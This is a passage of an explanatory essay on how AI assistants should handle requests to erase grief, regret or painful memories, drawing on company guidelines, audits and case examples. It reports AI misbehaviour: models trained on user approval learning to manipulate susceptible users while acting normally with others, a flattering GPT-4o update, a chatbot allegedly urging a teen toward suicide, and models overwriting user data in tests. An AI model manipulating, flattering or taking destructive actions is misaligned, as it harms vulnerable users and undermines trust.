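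An assistant that held the father to his original preferences would still be serving them in 20 years, even if he had changed his mind for good reasons of his own. If it instead tried to follow the preferences he would have had without the assistant, it would have to guess what they were.

### Four tests

No definition settles the matter, but an assistant still has to answer the father. It could apply several simpler tests.

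*Present consent* requires that the father agree now and understand what he is agreeing to. This respects his authority over his own life, which is also the point of Kolber's freedom of memory. He agrees at midnight, but a few hours earlier he would have refused. He also can't easily imagine what it would be like not to miss her, so his understanding of the choice is limited.

Under *reflection after a delay*, the test is whether he still wants the change next week. This would filter out most of what he says only because it is her birthday. He could even tell the assistant in advance, on a calm day, "If I ask you to delete her messages that night, put it off until Sunday." But waiting doesn't help someone who needs to sleep now. And if he spends the week talking to the assistant, its views may influence what he decides.

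Instead of waiting, an assistant could try to work out what the person would want if he were calm and knew all the facts. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of someone might be so different from the actual person that its opinions would no longer carry authority for him.

The *reversibility* test is whether he could undo the change. This works well for records, since the assistant can archive the voicemails where he won't come across them. But it works badly for desires, because an antidote won't protect him if the pill also removes his wish to take the antidote. A change that wears off is safer, because after a week the father would miss his daughter again and could decide whether the break had been worth having. Even a week can have permanent effects, though, if she calls and he doesn't care enough to answer.

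*Endorsement before and after* requires the father to approve of a change both before and after it happens. This is the best protection against relying on judgment that the change itself has altered, because his gratitude afterward can't make up for his refusal beforehand. However, an assistant might change him a little at a time over a year of conversations. He might approve of every small step both before and after taking it, and still end up somewhere he would have rejected at the start. The assistant would therefore have to compare the result with what he wanted when the conversations began.

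The table applies the tests to five possible changes, including one for Liz, who resents the girls who bullied her at school.

| Change | Consents now | Still wants it next week | Could undo it | Approves before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The father gets help falling asleep | Yes | Yes | It wears off | Yes |
| The assistant deletes the voicemails | Yes | No | Only with a copy | No |
| Nightly talks make the father stop missing his daughter | Yes, at midnight | No | Perhaps, but he wouldn't want to | Only after |
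| A severely depressed man, who thinks he deserves to suffer, gets treatment | No | No | Mostly | Only after |
| Liz lets go of her resentment after ten years of trying | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

The strictest test gives the same result for the depressed man as for the father's nightly talks, yet most people would encourage the depressed man to accept treatment and would leave the father's love for his daughter alone. The depressed man objects because of a belief about himself that is probably false and that his illness encourages, while the father objects out of love and has made no obvious mistake. The tests don't detect this difference, so whoever applies them also has to judge people's reasons. An assistant should therefore argue with the depressed man's belief and help him find a doctor, since it can't treat him against his will and shouldn't try to trick him into agreeing.

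### Whether acute grief undermines consent

The widow's request raises a related doubt. If she is overwhelmed by grief, perhaps her agreement to have it removed doesn't count.

Doctors don't usually treat grief as a loss of the ability to consent. In a 1988 article, Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso wrote that people consenting to treatment must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applies to them, and reason about the options. Most bereaved people can do all of this. English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show otherwise. Families agree to organ donation, which is irreversible, within hours of a death.

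Grief is most likely to affect the widow's expectations about the future. She may believe that she will always feel as she does tonight. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found in 1998 that people overestimated how long they would be unhappy after setbacks such as the end of a romance. They studied milder losses than hers, but the Danish studies of bereavement also suggest that permanent agony is unlikely. If she wants to do something drastic because she thinks the pain will never ease, an assistant can tell her that she is probably mistaken about how long it will last.

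Grief can also distort a refusal. The widow might turn down any help with sleeping because feeling better seems disloyal to her husband. If grief made her consent invalid, it would make her refusal invalid too, and someone else would have to decide whether she got relief. It seems better to accept her decisions and ask for more care as the stakes rise, as many doctors do when they assess a patient's ability to choose. An assistant can help her have a quiet evening without questioning her choice, but it can reasonably suggest that she wait before destroying her husband's letters.

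### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how they want their assistants to behave, and both acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to have. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including legal but dangerous ones, though it can express concern. It should care about their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants, without being paternalistic. How cautious Claude should be depends partly on how reversible a harm is, whether the person consented to the risk and how vulnerable they are.

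Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them every time. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

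The result of this test depends on when the person reflects. After a year of nightly conversations, the father might sincerely approve of his reliance on Claude because he has lost interest in seeing anyone else. Asking what he would have thought of that arrangement before it began would be more informative.

Anthropic also wants Claude to comfort people honestly, without telling even white lies. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It could point out that things are clearer in hindsight, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared.

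This is good advice for most owners, but if the dog had been visibly ill for weeks, talk of hindsight might falsely suggest that nobody could have known. Anthropic's rules forbid creating a false impression through selective emphasis, so Claude can choose which truths to dwell on only if that doesn't mislead the person. This is easy with the widow, because she really had sat up for three nights before she fell asleep. If the father asks whether he drove his daughter away, honesty may require Claude to say that it has heard only his side.

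Under the rules on honesty, if someone asks Claude to play a part, what it says in that part isn't a lie, because both of them know it is a performance. That would cover a simulation of the widow's husband, at least at first. But the woman whose griefbot told her about the scarf had agreed only to a performance, not to doubting her own memory.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models become more capable, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

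*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the five central values in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means that the model should understand what matters to people and help them pursue it. The others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care means considering the situation of everyone the model's work affects, keeping to the norms of the social or professional setting, and doing the job dependably.

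The version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already aimed to "maximize users' autonomy". Agency in the new sense requires more than autonomy, because a person can be free to choose and still need help choosing well.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI at length on the gap between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. This is the passage most relevant to the father. OpenAI doesn't want GPT to follow instructions too literally or aim for immediate approval. But it also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they might regret it and help them think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

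This limit is sensible because an assistant almost never knows a person's considered wish and usually has to infer it from a few messages. The father's case is unusually clear because he has said on calmer days what he wants, but he might have changed his mind since.

### The same request to both

Suppose the father told his assistant in March that he never wanted to stop missing his daughter. In June, on her birthday, he writes, "Every night at ten, remind me of the worst things she did, until I don't care any more." When the assistant reminds him of what he said in March, he says he knows and tells it to go ahead anyway.

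Both companies would want the assistant to be honest with him and would let it remind him of March and suggest starting with tonight. They would probably differ over what it should do once he had answered. Under OpenAI's approach, he has now reflected and decided, and GPT is only predicting that he will regret it, so it should probably help unless the plan seems likely to cause serious harm. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, and he has asked for a one-sided view.

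Claude should respect his decision too. But Anthropic also asks it to consider his long-term flourishing and avoid supporting unhealthy patterns, and he would be using Claude every night to weaken his love for his daughter. So Claude might help him sleep but decline to send the nightly reminders, and tell him it was declining.

The models differ here only in emphasis, and either could answer the other way. Anthropic warns Claude against moralising, and OpenAI's value of care could lead GPT to hesitate. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast, with OpenAI relying more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character. He also complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

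OpenAI's approach is easier to defend if the father's answer in June is his settled view, and Anthropic's if it is only a reaction to the birthday. A model could allow for both possibilities by helping him that night and offering to discuss the nightly plan again on Sunday. If he still wanted the plan then and could explain why, the model would have much less reason to refuse.

### The charge of paternalism

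Many people will object that a technology company has no business deciding which of their wishes is the real one. Isaiah Berlin warned in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that someone who claims to know what a person's "real" self wants can ignore what the person says and still claim to be acting in the name of that person's freedom. Appeals to a person's considered wish can be abused in the same way. For example, an assistant could refuse the father's request every night and tell him that, deep down, he agreed.

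One reply is that an assistant can question a choice without overriding it. A friend who asks a man "Are you sure?" before he deletes the last recordings of his daughter's voice still leaves the decision to him. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) goes further and explains why the company's models generally follow people's instructions rather than its view of what is good for them.

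But even a gentle question can become an obstacle if the assistant asks it every time. It can also influence millions of people. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If a company thinks people should treasure their grief, its assistant's questions could make many of them feel guilty for wanting a night off from it, even if the assistant never refuses a request.

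An assistant can reduce this risk by pointing to what the father himself said in March before it appeals to any general view about what fathers should feel. It should also ask him only once, and only about changes that are hard to undo.

### The charge of flattery for profit

Other critics have the opposite worry, that "serving the user's wishes" is a euphemism for telling people what they want to hear so that they come back. Momentary wishes are also the easiest for a company to measure, because users can press a thumbs-up button before they have formed a considered wish to report.

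There is some evidence that training a model on users' approval can lead it to manipulate or flatter them. In a 2024 experiment with simulated users, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later said that a training signal based on users' ratings may have contributed.

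Companies can reply, with some truth, that flattery is bad business in the long run because people stop trusting an assistant that agrees with everything. They can add that a company charging a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from another hour of conversation. But a subscriber who feels unable to cope without an assistant is unlikely to cancel, and a company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer.

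Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good and not because they feel compelled to. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude is central to the company's commercial success. The aim is good, but they work for a company that profits from Claude's popularity, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence that Claude achieves it.

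Users' satisfaction would be poor evidence that an assistant had served them well. People who have talked to an assistant every night for a year may say they are glad they did, but the conversations may have changed what they care about, and anyone who quit in disgust is unlikely to answer a survey. A fairer study would ask people at the start what they hoped for and what they would hate to lose. A year later, researchers could show them those answers and ask whether they had got what they wanted. The researchers could also check whether participants were sleeping better and seeing their friends, and whether the father had posted himself another reminder to write the card.

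## How an assistant should answer real requests

A company's rules describe how it wants its assistant to answer, but the assistant may answer differently. Researchers have begun to record what models say to people who are grieving or traumatised, and developers have published some measurements of their own.

### What models tell someone newly widowed

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of the treatments that language models recommend. The researchers wrote 19 short descriptions of people, most of whom had a condition such as depression or PTSD. They wrote each description in a clinician's voice, a relative's voice and the person's own, which included spelling mistakes. They followed each version with one of five questions, either an open one ("What would you recommend for me?") or one about medication, therapy, medical procedures or apps. They sent every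 combination to 41 models from eight developers, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers.

One description, close to the widow's situation, was of a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier. They cried a lot, slept badly and had little appetite, but were managing from day to day. The researchers included this description as a control because someone like this probably needs no treatment.

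The models' answers were mostly restrained. Answers to the open question contained five suggestions on average, compared with about 12 across all the descriptions. Of the answers to the open and therapy questions, 27% recommended complicated grief therapy, which Shear designed for people who are stuck in grief. The person had been bereaved for only three weeks, but 211 of the 246 answers that mentioned the therapy said that it was for persistent grief or that the person didn't need it now.

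This condition accompanied 95 of 103 mentions of the therapy to clinicians, but only 56 of 72 to mourners, who are more likely to take a recommendation at face value. The keyword search used to find the conditions missed some, so fewer than 35 answers recommended the therapy outright, but some did. Qwen Flash, for example, told a mourner that it would "strongly recommend" grief counselling, particularly complicated grief therapy.

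When the question was about medication, 79% of answers advised involving a professional and 19% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't a doctor. One answer to a clinician was more direct and advised against drug treatment because the symptoms were within the expected range.

The wording of the question greatly changed what models recommended. When asked about apps for the mourner, they recommended Calm, a meditation app, in 84% of answers, compared with only 1% of answers to the open question. Across all the descriptions, when someone asked about a particular kind of treatment, models were also much more likely to name treatments they had rated as poor first choices. This matters because people who want to end a feeling often already have a remedy in mind.

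The audit's results are reassuring for ordinary questions from people who are coping. But each model received only one message, without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their products, and nobody in the audit asked to stop grieving.

### What developers have measured

OpenAI's best-known figures on people in more serious trouble are no longer current. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that 0.15% of 900 million users is 1.35 million people a week.

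OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5, its main model at the time, had improved the model's answers. The share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91% in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. But the clinicians who judged such answers for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion.

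Newer models haven't improved steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that its flagship model scored 0.945 out of 1 on hard self-harm conversations, above GPT-5.5's 0.917 but below the older GPT-5.4's 0.987. OpenAI also replayed real conversations with the new model and predicted that the share of answers breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports large gains on conversations in which no single message reveals that someone may be in danger.

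Companies design these tests to be hard, so a model probably fails less often in everyday use. But the tests measure only whether an answer broke a rule, not whether the person slept that night or told anyone else how they felt.

### When ending the pain means ending a life

Someone who says "I want it to stop" may want a quiet evening or may be thinking of suicide. An assistant has to consider the risk of suicide before it helps them have a quiet evening.

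NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She hid how bad things were from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, but described it at length to ChatGPT. The chatbot suggested the 988 crisis line, and nobody knows whether she called. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes it kept her from opening up to other people. One case can't settle that, since Sophie might have told nobody even without the chatbot. But it shows that an assistant can give the right phone number and still leave someone alone with the problem. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to kill themselves need a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

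Many people never state the risk openly. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the psychologist Grin Lord says people usually show it through subtle behaviour over time. A bereaved person might write about joining the dead, call herself a burden, give away things she loves or ask how much of a medicine is dangerous.

An assistant that notices such signs should ask plainly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves. A 2014 research review by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide, although some people fear that the question will plant the idea.

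If the answer is yes, the assistant should find out whether the widow is in immediate danger and help her contact emergency services, a crisis line or a friend now. If she can't find the words, it can draft a text to her sister. It should also suggest moving anything she might use to harm herself out of reach. Her husband died of cancer, so his painkillers may still be in the house, and her sister could take them to a pharmacy.

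If the answer is no, the assistant should generally believe her and return to her request. Repeating a crisis number after every sad sentence could teach people to stop saying sad things. The assistant also shouldn't assume someone at the company will step in. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small group reviewing disturbing conversations can't keep up.

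### What the law allows

In 2025 several American states passed laws on AI and mental health. Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may use AI for paperwork but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Nevada barred companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricted what companies may do with users' data.

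Laws in New York and California require companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the companion isn't human. A griefbot probably counts as a companion chatbot, but it is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant does.

States can also use older laws against impersonating a professional. Axios reports that Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that some of the chatbots falsely presented themselves as licensed medical professionals.

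These laws restrict what a company may sell more than what an assistant may say. None of them stops an assistant from listening to the widow, explaining what grief therapy involves or suggesting a way to get to sleep. An assistant would be much more likely to break Illinois law if it called itself her therapist and led her through 16 sessions.

### Six requests

The table shows what someone holding each of the three broad positions would probably advise on six requests. The requests are invented, and all come from adults.

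| Request | Keep painful feelings | Let the person choose | Treat only illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widow wants to feel nothing | Keep her company, but don't numb her grief | Help, once she knows what numbness might cost her | Watch for depression and danger, and leave the grief alone |
| An assault survivor asks about propranolol | Accept it if the memory is ruining her life, but try therapy first | Give her the facts and let her decide with a doctor | Send her for an assessment and treat PTSD if she has it |
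| A divorced man wants his former wife out of every photo | Put the pictures away unaltered | Edit his own copies | Leave it to him, since it isn't a medical question |
| A driver who caused a death wants to hear that he didn't | Let the guilt stay, so that he can answer for what he did | Help him suffer less without deceiving him | Treat trauma or depression, and leave deserved guilt alone |
| A daughter wants the assistant to speak as her dead mother | Offer real letters and recordings instead | Play the part on clear terms | Involve a therapist if she is stuck in grief |
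| A father wants to stop caring about his estranged son | Ease the bad nights and leave the love alone | Help him detach if he still wants to after thinking it over | Check for depression, and otherwise offer company |

### The widow who wants to feel nothing

All three positions allow an assistant to help a widow rest from her grief for an evening, and none allows it to ignore the chance that she is suicidal. They differ more over whether it should keep numbing her grief if she comes back every night for the next six months.

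A good reply to her first message is short. She doesn't need an account of how grief works at midnight, or a list of treatments that she is unlikely to need at two months. It might go like this:

> I'm so sorry. I can't switch the feeling off, but I can help you get through tonight. When you say you want to feel nothing, are you thinking about killing yourself? If you are, we'll get someone on the phone with you now. If you aren't, would you like to talk about him, or would you rather take your mind off it for an hour? I could take you through some slow breathing or find you something dull to listen to. Could you ring your sister this late?

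The assistant doesn't assume that she wants to talk. It also doesn't promise that she will feel better soon, because nobody can know that at two months.

If she mentions that she has been drinking to get to sleep, the assistant should warn her against combining alcohol with sleeping tablets and suggest that she see her doctor. If she asks for the same hour off every night for a month, the assistant should mention the pattern and ask how her days are going, because she may be resting at night and rebuilding her life during the day, or she may have stopped leaving the house.

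### The survivor who asks about propranolol

Suppose a woman writes three months after an assault: "I read that propranolol can take the fear out of a memory. How do I get some?" People in all three camps would want her to get accurate information and see a doctor. They would disagree mainly about whether she needs a diagnosis before she can get the drug.

The assistant can tell her that the trials disagree, that the drug didn't beat a placebo in the larger French one, and that several talking therapies have much better evidence. She may not know about these therapies. A model would probably mention one if she asked an open question or asked about therapy. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, 92% of answers to those two questions about a veteran with PTSD recommended EMDR. But she has asked about one drug, and models tend to answer only what they are asked.

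Propranolol needs a prescription in the United States and Britain. American regulators haven't approved it for PTSD, but a doctor may still prescribe it for that. An assistant can't examine someone who asks for the drug or take responsibility for the result, so it shouldn't work out a dose or help them get pills without a doctor. It can explain why people with asthma must avoid the drug and why an overdose is dangerous. It can also help them write down their symptoms, other medicines and questions for a doctor's appointment.

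Current models are already cautious about giving doses to laypeople, which seems sensible. When they mentioned either of two antipsychotic drugs as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 answers to clinicians but in only four of 82 answers to patients and relatives.

The same caution can go too far if it keeps people from learning that a treatment exists, because they can't ask a doctor about a drug they haven't heard of. Only one drug is approved in the US for binge-eating disorder. When asked the open question, models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. The disorder was named only in the clinicians' version of the question and just described in the patients' version, which may explain part of the gap.

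The date of the assault changes what is urgent. If someone raped her yesterday, she needs to know tonight that medicine to prevent HIV must start within three days, and that emergency contraception also has a time limit. The assistant should ask whether she is safe and tell her where she can get medical care, whether or not she wants to involve the police. If she wants to give a statement, writing down what she remembers before any treatment for the memory would protect her account.

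### The divorced man and every photo

A man wants to remove his former wife from 11,000 pictures, and an assistant with access to his computer could do it overnight. The request in an earlier section was to edit one picture for a hallway.

Everyone could accept hiding the pictures. Apple's and Google's photo apps let people see less of a chosen person in automatic albums, which removes many of the unwelcome surprises without inventing any scenery. A good reply would offer this first. If he still wants edited pictures for the wall, the assistant should make them. People have cut former spouses out of photographs with scissors for over a century, and he doesn't need to justify his request to the assistant.

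But people who used scissors often had the negative. The assistant should therefore:

1. copy all the originals to a drive or account that doesn't synchronise with his phone;
2. open a sample of the copies to check that they work;
3. edit only duplicates, and label each one as edited;
4. start with the few pictures that he sees every day;
5. tell him where the originals are, and suggest that a relative keep a second set.

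A phone's deleted-items folder isn't enough, because it usually empties itself after a month or two, and most people need longer than that to get over a divorce.

These steps also protect him from mistakes by the assistant. In a difficult test of whether models avoid overwriting users' data, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 out of 1, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and the smallest model in the family scored 0.73. Researchers had made the work in the test easy to damage, so the scores don't predict what would happen to a photo library. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely to take destructive actions, but a backup would still let him recover from a mistake.

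If he also asks the assistant to destroy the originals, even someone who believes firmly in free choice should hesitate, because his daughter may want them. The assistant can offer to send them to her or his former wife first.

### The driver who wants to hear that it wasn't his fault

A man looks at a message on his phone, drives through a red light and kills a woman on a crossing. Five weeks later, he asks an assistant to convince him that it wasn't his fault.

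None of the three positions supports lying to him. A defender of free choice might say that he can ask for a one-sided argument, as he might ask a debating partner for one, and his lawyer will presumably prepare a similar one. But he wants to believe the argument, and it would comfort him only as long as he forgot why the assistant had made it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but Williams thought they would feel some doubt about him if he accepted this too readily. The man with the phone bears more responsibility, so he needs a different kind of comfort.

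Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck suggests one. Many drivers glance at a phone and get home safely. They were as careless as this man, and only luck separates them from him. This doesn't excuse him, but it does count against his belief that he is uniquely wicked. A reply could use that point:

> I can't tell you it wasn't your fault. From what you've told me, you looked at your phone and went through a red light, and if I did say that, I think you'd know I was only trying to be kind. But you've also called yourself a murderer, and that isn't true. You didn't mean to hurt her, and you stayed and called for help. Plenty of people look at their phones and get home safely, and they were being just as careless. That doesn't undo what happened. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself? Is anyone with you tonight?

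The assistant relies on his account and says so in its reply. If he had written that he wasn't sure what colour the light was, the assistant would need to leave that question to the investigators.

Later on, the assistant can help him find treatment if he can't sleep or drive, and help him think about what he might do for her family. He should speak to a lawyer before he writes to them, and he should know that conversations with an assistant generally lack the legal protection of conversations with a lawyer. Talking to other people in his position may help him more than any argument. Maryann Gray, a psychologist who accidentally killed an eight-year-old boy with her car in 1977, founded a website for people who have unintentionally killed or injured someone.

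### The daughter who wants to hear from her mother

A 31-year-old woman pastes in some of her dead mother's messages and asks the assistant to reply as her mother. People who want to preserve painful feelings would encourage her to reread the messages instead. People who favour choice would let the assistant play the part. Both would object if the role-play gave her false beliefs about her mother, so how the assistant plays the part matters more than whether it agrees to.

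If a woman asks an assistant to play her mother using her mother's messages, the assistant could first tell her that it will imitate her mother's style, that it won't make up events or opinions, and that she can stop at any time. If she asks, "Did you forgive me for missing your birthday?", it should stop playing her mother. It can look for anything her mother wrote about the birthday and tell her if it finds nothing. She could later remember invented forgiveness as real, however wonderful it might feel to hear.

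The assistant must also stop playing the mother if the daughter may be in danger. If she writes "I'll be with you soon, Mum," she could be planning to visit the grave or to die, and a loving answer in her mother's voice could be disastrous. In a 2024 lawsuit, Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot playing a fictional character had urged her 14-year-old son to "come home" shortly before he killed himself. The company later stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

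If the daughter is 14, the assistant shouldn't play her mother at all, because a girl who has just lost her mother would find it hard to keep an emotional distance from a substitute. The assistant can still help her write to her mother, or think of questions to ask her father and aunts while they still remember the answers. It should encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts, such as a teacher if things are bad at home.

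OpenAI says it trains GPT-6 Astra not to present itself to people under 18 as a substitute for real relationships, and that the model follows its rules for teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the charity Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas when it ran its own test. Companies also have to estimate many users' ages, so an assistant should take notice when someone mentions homework or a bedtime, whatever age the account lists.

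### The father who wants to stop caring

A man's 29-year-old son stopped speaking to him two years ago after a quarrel about money. The man writes only, "Make me stop caring about him." Unlike the father in the previous section, he has never told the assistant what he wants on calmer days.

The assistant should find out what the father means. He may want to stop checking his son's profile at two in the morning, stop sending money that nobody acknowledges, stop hoping for a call, or stop loving his son. All three positions would support helping him stop the checking and the payments. The assistant could suggest that he delete the app, and help him decide in advance how much he is willing to lend and what he would say if his son rang. If his son has threatened him, the assistant should help him stay safe first.

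The assistant shouldn't try to ease the father's pain by turning him against his son. It has heard only one side of the quarrel, so it has no grounds for calling the son a narcissist, even if the father would find that a relief. It can truthfully say that two years of silence is very painful and that he can't end it alone. The family therapist Pauline Boss calls losses like this, where the person is gone but not dead, "ambiguous loss". Some people find comfort in learning that the experience has a name.

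He may also be wrong that the silence is permanent. Rin Reczek and colleagues followed thousands of Americans over many years and found that 69% of those estranged from their fathers later stopped being estranged. Their definition of estrangement included people who had some contact but weren't close, so complete silence may last longer. Still, the figure gives him a reason to avoid anything that would make it hard to respond to a call.

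If he comes back a month later and says he has thought about it and is tired of hoping, the assistant can help him live as though his son won't call. He could turn the spare bedroom into a study and make plans for Christmas. He may find that he cares less once he has other things to do, and if his son does call, he can still decide how he feels about it.
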